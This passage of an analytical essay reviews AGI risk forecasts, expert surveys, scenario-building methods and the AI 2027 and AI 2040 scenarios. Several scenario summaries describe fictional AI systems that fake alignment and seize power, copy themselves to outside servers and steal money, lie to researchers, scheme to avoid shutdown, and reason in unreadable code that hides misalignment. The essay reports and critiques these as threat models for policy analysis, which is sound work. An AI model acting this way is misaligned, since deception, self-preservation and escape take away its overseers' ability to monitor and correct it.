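There are good reasons to doubt the MIT probabilities. Nobody has a track record of predicting unprecedented disasters. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. These experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, which they may find especially alarming.

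An average can hide disagreement, as with AI Impacts' combined dates. Panelists seem to have been split on AI with conflicting goals. Some thought the danger implausible with current systems, while others thought it could quickly become catastrophic. On average, they gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than they gave false information, but a lower overall severity, so they must also have put more weight on mild outcomes.

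Saeri and colleagues accept most of these points. They chose specialists because general forecasters would not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart, though they say this may have made the probabilities less accurate. They present the averages as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies, and treat 10% as a reference line for comparing risks.

They also say that the averages are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This is weak support, because if the true probabilities were ten times lower, dangerous capabilities would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and none of the 24 risks would reach 10%. Even toxic content kept at least a 5% chance after mitigation, which suggests that people who divide 100 points among five boxes seldom leave the last one almost empty.

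The comparison between the two scenarios is less sensitive to exaggeration than the probabilities themselves, because the proportional reductions would stay the same if the experts doubled every probability. But the comparison would be distorted if they lowered their second answers merely because the question seemed to call for it. The order of the risks is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps considerably with the one for competitive dynamics (12% to 21.6%). These intervals account only for chance in who took part, not for errors the experts share.

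### The European study and the policies people want

The benefits of mitigation also depend on whether anyone carries it out. If there were an even chance that governments and companies would make the efforts in the MIT scenario, the risk from dangerous capabilities would be about 16.8%, halfway between the two forecasts, and the expected reduction would be 22% instead of 44%.

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked European experts how likely and how desirable various policies were. They invited 203 people, and 29 answered at least one of two questionnaires between April and June 2024, shortly before the EU's AI Act entered into force. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups, and only three came from industry.

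This was a policy Delphi, meant to set out disagreements, so Ojanen and colleagues let new people join the second round and did not ask anyone to revise earlier answers. Twelve people took part in both rounds. Where the experts agreed, they did so without pressure from the organisers to reach a consensus, but also without testing their views against one another's arguments.

In the first round, the experts rated statements about the future from 1 (very unlikely or very undesirable) to 5 (very likely or very desirable), with 3 as neutral. The table gives their average ratings for six of the statements.

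| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties or international bodies govern AI robustly by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU creates new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems become central to the EU's success in AI | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
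| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this pattern a "desirability-probability gap", because the experts wanted global governance and citizen participation most but thought them among the least likely policies. The ratings only partly support this. The experts thought severe restrictions on large models were even less likely, but only mildly wanted them. They were more undecided than pessimistic about global governance, which a little over a third thought unlikely and just over a quarter thought likely.

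The experts could also call a policy desirable without having to choose it over anything else. When they had to rank five aspects of AI governance by importance, citizen participation came last, though by a small margin. Some of the gap may therefore come from experts approving of policies that they would give up for something else.

Ojanen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to slow lawmaking. The AI Act took years to draft, and many people still thought it rushed. They also blame talk of a race towards AGI, which makes any measure that slows a company down look like losing the race. About four in five of the experts expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up. One academic disagreed that laws must keep pace with technology, arguing that a law sets out a society's values and that new technologies must conform to them.

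Four-fifths of the experts disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry to regulate itself. One noted that AI companies in the UK had promised early access to their models for testing but had not provided it. Among forums for international cooperation, the experts gave the lowest rating to the UN system, where the Millennium Project wants to place an AGI agency. They rated technical standards bodies and agreements among smaller groups of countries higher.

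### Enforcement and the scope of the law

In the second round, 18 experts rated six ways to keep the EU's AI rules effective as the technology changes. Their average ratings for importance, again out of 5, were:

- Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities to enforce the rules: 4.44.
- Updates through secondary rules, which the European Commission can issue without a new law: 3.94.
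- A definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology: 3.61.
- A risk-based approach, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses: 3.61.
- Standards developed with industry: 3.56.
- Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision before they have to comply fully: 3.39.

Two-thirds of the experts gave enforcement resources the highest rating. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the lasting value of AI regulation will depend more on enforcement and implementation than on the law's original scope or technical details. Several respondents had seen this with the EU's data protection law, which they thought the Commission had enforced weakly. The study also cites the legal scholar Ibáñez Colomo, who used the history of EU telecommunications law to argue that continued political commitment matters more than clever drafting.

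The finding is plausible, but the wording of the question favoured it. Few people would call "sufficient" resources unimportant, just as few of the Millennium Project's participants opposed a working off-switch, while a definition of AI or a sandbox may be good or bad depending on its details. Enforcement also can't make up for everything a law leaves out, since even a well-staffed authority has no power over a danger the law doesn't cover.

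Only one person from industry took part in the second round. Ojanen and colleagues doubt that this affected the result, because companies also want legal certainty. But a company can want clear rules without wanting a powerful agency to enforce them, so a panel with more industry members might have rated enforcement lower.

The experts rated how important enforcement is for keeping the rules effective, so their answers do not show how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The MIT study's figures do not show this either, because its description of pragmatic efforts leaves out whether governments pass new laws and how strictly they enforce them. Researchers could find out by asking the same experts to forecast the risk under one fixed law, first with a well-funded regulator and then with a weak one.

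The European experts were also unsure they would get the enforcement they considered so important, rating the chance of a powerful AI Office only slightly above neutral. The EU has since moved to loosen some of its rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that Ojanen and colleagues fear could remove some of the tools authorities need to enforce the AI Act. PPC Land reports that in May 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the Act's obligations for high-risk uses of AI until 2027.

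## Scenario sets built by combining uncertainties

The European experts were unsure whether governments would enforce strong rules on AI. Scenario sets let officials plan for either outcome. Researchers can choose the scenarios by morphological analysis, which systematically combines uncertain factors. The main example for AGI is a set of five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published in 2025.

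### How morphological analysis works

1. List the factors that are uncertain and could change a decision.
2. Give each factor a few possible states.
3. Form every combination of those states.
4. Discard combinations that contradict themselves.
5. Group the rest, and write up a few that differ in useful ways.

Suppose planners choose three factors and answer each with yes or no. Their factors are whether AI automates most AI research, whether the United States and China race to gain a military advantage from AI, and whether a binding treaty limits the most powerful models. This gives eight combinations:

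| AI automates research | US–China race | Binding treaty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Keep: slow progress, few rules |
| No | No | Yes | Keep: slow progress under a treaty |
| No | Yes | No | Discard: too little to race for |
| No | Yes | Yes | Discard: too little to race for |
| Yes | No | No | Keep: fast progress, few rules |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep: fast progress under a treaty |
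| Yes | Yes | No | Keep: arms race |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Discard: the race would break the treaty |

Five combinations remain. If the planners think a treaty would change little while progress is slow, they can merge the first two and write four scenarios.

Of the three discarded combinations, only the last is close to a contradiction. Discarding the other two relies on a judgement that could be wrong, because governments might race for AI that they only expect to become powerful.

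The number of combinations grows quickly, so planners usually check pairs of states instead of whole combinations. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs, and each pair planners rule out removes 128 combinations.

### An early study with expert ratings

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), from the National Intelligence University in the United States, applied the method to 14 factors. Each factor had three or four states, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They asked people to rate how likely each state was and how it would affect society and security. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, perhaps because the impact questions required more speculation. They recruited machine-learning researchers, safety staff at AI companies and intelligence analysts, but also visitors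 to online forums on AI alignment, so the sample probably leaned towards people already worried about AI.

The table shows some of the average ratings, on a scale up to 1. A higher impact means more disruption.

| State | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning AI systems' goals remains the main unsolved problem | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| AI systems seek power, and people may well lose control | 0.65 | 0.84 |
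| Countries engage in an AI arms race | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| AI improves slowly, over decades | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| International governance is weak | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| International governance is strong, with inspections | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The likelihood ratings are not probabilities, although Kilian and colleagues sometimes report them as percentages. Respondents gave 0.42 to advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 0.66 to 20–40 years and 0.43 to more than 40 years. Only one of these can happen, yet the ratings add up to 1.51. The 0.65 rating for power-seeking therefore doesn't mean experts saw a 65% chance of it.

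The impact ratings do not reliably rank the factors. The gap in ratings is 0.68 between the fastest and slowest progress, 0.58 between weak and strong international governance, and 0.42 between having to invent a new safety technique for every system and being able to rely on today's techniques. But a jump to superintelligence within days is a far more extreme event than poor cooperation between governments, so a larger gap for speed of progress is unsurprising. Respondents also never compared two futures that differed in only one factor.

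The researchers scored each pair of states by averaging the two likelihood ratings. Human-level AI was rated 0.51 and a competitive race to build it 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. Two states cannot be more likely together than the less likely one is alone, so if these ratings were probabilities, the chance of both would be at most 0.51. It would be 0.28 if the states were independent.

An algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers turned each group into a future:

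- **Balancing Act:** countries turn inward, AI improves slowly, and cyberattacks are the main danger.
- **Accelerating Change:** a few companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** many connected AI agents develop goals that people didn't intend.
- **Emergence:** a non-Western state in an arms race suddenly develops superintelligence before 2042, and it seeks power.

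States with similar scores do not necessarily fit together in one scenario. Accelerating Change, for instance, combines fierce competition between countries with improving safety standards, a pairing the researchers call less intuitive.

### How the Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, present five scenarios without ratings or probabilities. To build them, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could alter major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash, for example, because backlash would matter mainly by making a treaty more likely. The nine remaining questions were whether:

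- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps;
- AI can make AI research at least three times faster;
- safeguards prevent large-scale misuse;
- a known method keeps AI aligned even when people can no longer judge its work;
- the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival;
- one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else;
- anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations;
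- the US and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to win an AI race;
- at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU have agreed to binding limits on powerful models.

The Centre's list of uncertainties includes alignment, regulation and pace, but omits control, meaning people's ability to detect and shut down a misaligned system. Control still affects the finished scenarios, but the Centre didn't vary it systematically.

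The Centre also discarded some combinations that were not contradictory. It left alignment out of scenarios where AI does not automate research, reasoning that weaker systems are less dangerous, so a failure of alignment could not determine the outcome of these slower scenarios. It also excluded futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, even though it found them plausible, because misuse was more relevant to policy. The set therefore can't show how often open models would lead to harm.

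Similarly, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, published by Britain's Government Office for Science in 2023, deliberately excluded largely benign futures. The office's latest set of scenarios includes one in which AI causes less disruption than expected, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

Twenty outside experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the Centre for Future Generations' draft scenarios, but did not vote or rate anything. To avoid commercial influence, the Centre excluded people who worked for AI companies. The experts' comments changed the scenarios. The Centre had assumed that an arms race would end in war, and added a second ending, a lasting standoff, after experts argued that governments might be more cautious. Two of the experts, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, belong to the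 group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, so any resemblance between the two projects is weak evidence that either is right.

### Five scenarios and ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* starts each scenario in mid-2025 and gives it two endings. The Centre assumed that the computing power used for the largest training runs would at first grow 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest.

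| Scenario | Pace | State of safety | Who holds power | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls by late 2026 as good training data runs out | AI is too limited for misalignment to be the main danger, but users can strip safeguards from open models | Many developers | AI shares crash, or criminals use open models in a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | Steady; AI makes research about 50% faster | Agents make mistakes and still need people to supervise them | Five American companies | Office workers lose jobs, or companies threaten to leave Europe unless it weakens its rules |
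| Diplomacy | Fast, then more cautious after an accident in 2027 | Alignment lags behind AI's abilities | Governments and, in one ending, a few licensed companies | An AI agent copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000 |
| Arms race | Fast, through secret state projects | Governments push safety aside | The US and Chinese governments | War over Taiwan, or a nuclear standoff and lasting mistrust |
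| Take-off | Explosive; by mid-2028 AI does nearly all AI research at two companies | Minimal checks; AI seems aligned, but nobody can verify it | An American and a Chinese company, then AI systems | Terrorists release an engineered virus, and in one ending AI systems seize power |

Both endings of a scenario follow from the same events, so readers can see which factor the writers made decisive. In Take-off, the companies, the pace of progress and the policies are identical until 2030. In one ending, AI systems mostly act in people's interests and the economy grows by more than 10% a year. In the other, the systems have only been pretending to act in people's interests. In 2032 they kill dozens of leaders, then design a single successor that takes over the world. The endings differ because the AI systems were aligned only in the first. Progress had been too fast for researchers to find out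 whether they were aligned.

Even in the good ending, where AI is aligned, people have little control. They still hold leading positions, but by 2030 their job is to approve what AI recommends.

Regulation has mixed effects in Diplomacy. After the accident, the United States and China agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models, but allow research on them to continue. In one ending, researchers learn to detect and then prevent deception by AI, and a treaty enforced by the International Atomic Energy Agency requires companies to use these methods. In the other, the ban on releases keeps outside researchers away from the models they need to study, and alignment falls further behind. Whether regulation reduces risk therefore depends partly on whether safety researchers keep their access to the models.

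The Arms race endings depend on neither alignment nor regulation. China invades Taiwan in one and blockades it in the other.

Without probabilities, these scenarios show how a factor could matter, but not how much. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it so that policymakers would take each future seriously. Its staff still list as a main finding that futures without disruption are "unlikely", because wide use of existing AI would already change work and culture. The scenarios themselves cannot support this finding, since the writers chose which futures to include.

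The set also has no future in which people permanently choose not to build AGI. In Plateau, technical limits prevent them from building it. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in California, has explored this gap with two scenarios. In one, people avoid AGI and rely on narrower AI tools, and in the other, they keep its development decentralised. The institute considers both futures worth aiming for, so the scenarios don't show what is likely either.

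### The 2030–2040 window and Europe's preparedness

Two of the Centre's scenario writers, Daan Juijn and Bengüsu Özcan, also worked on *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper with RAND about whether Europe should plan for AGI soon. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and concludes that it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. It gives no probability for this window and states explicitly that it does not claim AGI is likely by any particular date.

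The researchers reviewed about 300 works and looked for anything that would stop progress before AGI. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about fivefold a year. Every eight months, better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given result. Together, these trends had the same effect as increasing computing power about 15-fold a year. The researchers found that shortages of data, electricity or money might slow progress, but saw no clear reason for it to stop.

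The absence of a known obstacle makes AGI by 2040 possible, but doesn't make it probable. Negele and colleagues take seriously the objection that AGI may need several fundamentally new ideas, even if computing power keeps growing. Some of the forecasts they cite also give dates later than their window. A 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI combined forecasts based on people's judgement into a 57% chance that by 2050 AI would transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts from explicit models gave only 27%. Both figures predate much of the recent progress.

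Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe is not adequately prepared. European governments know too little about the most advanced AI, and Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Its companies' models trail the best by six to twelve months. They warn that Europe may have to choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind economically. They recommend that the president of the European Commission order a report on AGI preparedness, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

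They also argue that Europe cannot treat AGI merely as a regulatory problem. In one of the Big AI endings, the EU steps up enforcement, American companies begin to suspend their services, and Europe has nothing to replace them with. A regulator that depends on the companies it regulates may not be able to enforce its rules. But greater European capacity would not necessarily make AI safer. More data centres could give the EU bargaining power or add another competitor to the race.

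### Twenty policies for all five scenarios

In 2026 the Centre looked for policies that would help Europe in every scenario. Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* starts from more than forty options. Evaluators scored each for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the five scenarios, and the Centre kept twenty. It considers six of them very urgent:

- a unified EU capital market, so that AI companies can raise more money;
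- pay close to industry levels for AI experts in government;
- special zones where companies can get permits for data centres quickly;
- AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure;
- research to make AI models harder to misuse;
- basic research on AI safety.

The other fourteen proposals fall into three groups. To strengthen the economy, the Centre proposes agile research agencies, EU-wide company rules and taxes that depend less on wages. To make Europe less vulnerable, it proposes a high-security data centre, more leverage over chip supplies, tools against AI-enabled manipulation, less dependence on others for energy and materials, and a larger role for European industry in supplying AI. To increase Europe's influence, it proposes simpler digital rules, partnerships with countries such as Canada and Japan, wider use of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a shared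 laboratory called a "CERN for AI", technology to verify international agreements, and joint projects on problems such as climate change.

Most of these policies would make Europe richer or more independent, and only some directly concern safety. None is designed to slow AI down, and the investment in data centres could speed it up. Slowing AI could still be a good idea, but the Centre for Future Generations favoured policies that perform well in every scenario and are politically feasible. A limit on training more powerful models might be vital in Take-off but pointless in Plateau, so it would do poorly on both criteria.

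For example, one policy could bring a benefit of 2 points in every scenario, while another could bring 50 points in Take-off but do 1 point of harm in each of the others. Only the first would pass the Centre's test, but the second would be better on average if Take-off had more than about a 6% chance. A government would need an estimate of that chance to choose between them.

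## AI 2027 and AI 2040, two scenarios by the same group

The Centre for Future Generations gave no probability for Take-off, its scenario of explosive progress. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, has published a similar story as a forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company that automates its programming in March 2027 and develops superintelligence by December.

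In July 2026 the group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2027* describes what its authors thought might well happen, while *AI 2040*, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", describes what they want governments to do. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

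### How the group wrote AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In a shorter scenario he wrote in 2021, he anticipated several later developments, including American limits on chip exports. His co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The group wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and began again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They considered the later chapters much less certain because, in the scenario, AI speeds up AI research from 2027.

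Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group chose the format because they thought hardly anyone had worked out in detail what a transition to superintelligence would look like, and they hoped a concrete story would reach people who would not read an abstract argument. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

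AI 2027 has two endings. The group wrote the first, in which the company keeps racing, without aiming for a particular outcome. It then wrote the second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Because the second ending was partly an attempt to find a good outcome, its inclusion does not mean that the group considered the two equally likely.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

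The fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can do AI research, because each improvement then helps to produce the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | State of OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 is a useful but scatterbrained coding assistant | 1.5 |
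| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers | 25 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed | 50 |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which can do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times their normal speed. Yet research goes only four times as fast, because experiments need time on scarce computers and people are still better at deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill AI 2027 calls "research taste". Research speeds up further once AI acquires this skill.

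The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which the group thinks account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress about five times faster overall.

The authors forecast how long each step takes by estimating how long people would need without AI, then adjusting for the speedup from AI. For example, a step that would take people ten years would take less than five months at a steady multiplier of 25. This makes the later dates very sensitive to the multipliers. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything in about a year. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, and the slowest case would give governments about five years to respond.

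In AI 2027, alignment falls behind as AI research speeds up. OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written set of goals and rules, but nobody can check whether a model has adopted them. Outside a few areas where researchers can verify the answers, training rewards a model for seeming honest as much as for being honest. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain, which is not always what is good. Agent-4's main drives are to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It understands that OpenBrain wants something else and is willing to scheme against the company.

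From Agent-3 on, the models also stop reasoning in English and use strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 says that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story should be more optimistic. Much of the danger therefore depends on one technical choice that companies had not yet made when the scenario was written.

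### Where the two endings part

OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has lied to them about research into how AI systems work internally. They suspect it lied because this research would expose its goals. The news leaks and causes an outcry. OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials must decide whether to keep using the AI or return to a less capable model. The evidence is frightening but inconclusive. China, which stole Agent-2 earlier in the year, is only a few months behind, and the people making the decision would lose power by slowing down.

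| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment work | OpenBrain builds ever stronger systems and trusts their excellent test results | OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and returns to models whose reasoning people can read, so researchers catch misalignment as it emerges |
| Oversight | People who try to resist the rollout lose credibility | Outside researchers join the alignment work, and a committee of company leaders and officials takes charge |
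| Government action | The US government uses the AI throughout the military and in policymaking | The US government combines the leading American AI projects to give OpenBrain more computing power |
| Outcome | The AI waits until it has enough robots, then kills everyone with a biological weapon | A superintelligence aligned with the committee makes a deal with China's misaligned one, and prosperity follows |

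The endings diverge over whether to slow down, but they differ in other ways too. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain also changes how its models reason, brings in outside experts and gains computing power from its American rivals. The extra computing power lets it slow down without losing its lead to China. Because these changes happen together, readers can't tell from the comparison how much a slower pace would have achieved alone. General rules for AI developers play little part in either ending.

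The slowdown ending is also a narrow success. The superintelligence is aligned with a small committee, not with humanity, and the result is good because the committee happens to use its power in ways that largely benefit the world. A reader who trusts such a committee less could see the ending as a warning about alignment without outside control.

The second ending also requires Agent-4 to accept being shut down, which the group later doubted. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* calls it plausible that such a capable and misaligned system would fight back, and explores a world in which it does. If Agent-4 would fight back, OpenBrain would have to slow down earlier, while people could still switch the system off.

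### Why 2027 was not the group's median

The group considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Many people have mistaken 2027 for the median, so the group added a correction to the scenario in November 2025. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, only the first milestone in the chain, was 2030.

One passage in *AI 2027* may have added to the confusion, because it describes the events of 2027 as roughly the authors' median guess. The passage is about how quickly AI improves once it can do most of a research engineer's job, not the year it reaches that point. *AI 2027* combines the authors' most likely starting date with a typical speed of improvement from then on.

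### How the timeline model works

The group's first model relied on METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. According to METR, the horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The group extended the trend and added time for the gap between METR's tidy test tasks and real work.

The result depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up. If AI can handle two-hour tasks and needs to handle tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the length of task it can handle must double ten times. At four months per doubling, that takes 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 26 months, and after 40 months the task length is infinite.

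In December 2025 the group replaced this model with a more elaborate one. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) divides the path into three stages: AI automates coding, then research taste, and an intelligence explosion follows. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, a milestone AI reaches when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This milestone is similar to the superhuman coder of AI 2027 but somewhat easier to reach. It concerns only coding, so its date is not comparable with 2050, the year the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for AGI.

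METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the new model as complex and fragile. The new model has 33 adjustable numbers, while METR's alternative has 8. One of those 33 numbers determines how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and changing it could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The group agrees that this is a serious weakness. People disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up, and nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

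### How the dates moved

The group's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Later than 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| After July 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

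In July 2025 the group had already pushed back the median in its first model by a year and a half. Because the Automated Coder is the easier milestone, the table understates how much Lifland's timelines lengthened during 2025.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the move back towards earlier dates mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time each doubling takes from 5.5 months to 4, which saves 15 months over ten doublings. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he also reduced the length of the tasks an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one, which saves about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The group also noted that Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year and gave some weight to AI company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner.

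After publishing AI 2040, the group added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and another, which the group trusts most, based on how much AI already speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the second method assumes that the part of the speedup above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, this gives a date of spring 2028.

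Today's speedup is hard to measure. In a survey that Anthropic ran in April 2026, its staff reported a fourfold speedup on average, while a METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2. With Kokotajlo's other two figures unchanged, the Automated Coder would be 13 months away if today's speedup is fourfold, and 33 months away if it is 1.2.

The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But its members chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. They also compared events so far with AI 2027 and estimated that progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

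Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland for this update, thought the model's forecasts were too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its probability of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises a July interview in which Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research, a later stage than automated coding.

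The group also clarified that it now bases its dates on the assumption that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, it had not made clear whether the forecasts allowed for government intervention, and its members had made different assumptions. The latest medians are therefore forecasts of how soon AI could reach each milestone if nobody slowed it down, which is compatible with the group's hope that somebody will.

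### What AI 2040 recommends

The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors for the second scenario: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Alexander contributed some of the writing and explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he gives his own opinions. The story begins in a world like that of AI 2027, but the United States makes only good decisions. All other countries behave as the authors think they really would, which includes cheating when that benefits them. America's actions in the scenario are therefore recommendations, and the rest is an attempt to forecast what would follow.

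In outline, the plan works as follows:

1. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI models convinces the US government that it can't control the race alone. It proposes joint regulation to China, and China agrees.
2. Both countries declare where their AI chips are and pause the training of new models while they negotiate, according to the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move almost all chips to data centres that the other side can inspect.
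3. Companies resume training under shared rules. They must publish their research, and no model may exceed a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop raising the ceiling when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. They use this AI to solve the alignment problem, along with many others.
5. Around 2040, once they are very certain that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over a few matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders still make policy. Only then does AI go on to develop superintelligence.

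The deal uses the ceiling to ban a runaway intelligence explosion. AI may still help with research, but no company or country may let it improve itself so quickly that people lose track of what it can do.

Inspectors have to establish where the chips are and how data centres use them. The authors think locating the chips is feasible because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips and most chips sit in enormous data centres. They estimate that the two governments could account for 98.5% of existing chips. Monitoring how the chips are used would require equipment that does not exist yet, but the authors think it would take only one or two years to develop. Each side would know roughly how much the other could hide, so the deal does not depend on trust.

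The duty to publish covers all AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls it the main way the countries decide what to regulate, because outside experts can see what every developer is doing and object to it. The duty also weakens the incentive to race, since no company can profit from keeping a discovery to itself. Companies would keep training and selling their own models, and other countries would get access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

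The slowdown in the scenario applies only to the most advanced AI. The economy still roughly doubles in size every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work. The government pays every citizen a dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033. The authors expect more growth under the treaty than most economists expect from AI without one, whereas critics of regulation often warn that it would sacrifice growth. Readers who doubt the authors' forecast have reason to expect the plan to cost more than the authors suggest.

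### Why the delay has to serve alignment

The group expects that any agreement to slow down will eventually fail and that the race will then resume. It therefore sees delay as reducing the danger only if alignment research advances faster than AI capabilities in the meantime.

Suppose superintelligence is three years of capability research away and a reliable alignment method is nine years of alignment research away. Without a deal, superintelligence arrives six years before the alignment method. If a deal slows both kinds of research to a third of their speed, superintelligence arrives in year 9 and the alignment method in year 27, so the gap grows to 18 years. If the deal slows only capability research, both arrive in year 9. But if this deal collapses after five years and capability research returns to full speed, superintelligence arrives in year 6, almost three years before anyone can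 align it.

Alexander gives four reasons why the time available is limited:

- Treaties break down. The nuclear agreements between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- A country might keep some chips hidden. The authors calculate that a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion, but it would get there eventually.
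- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so dangerous AI will one day need so little hardware that no inspector could find it.
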